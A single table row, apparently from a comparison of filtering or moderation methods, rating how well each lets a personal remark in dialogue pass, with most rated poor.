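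| Personal remark in dialogue (should pass) | poor (R) | poor (R) | poor (M) | fair (M) | poor (R) | good if the prompt exempts it (R) |
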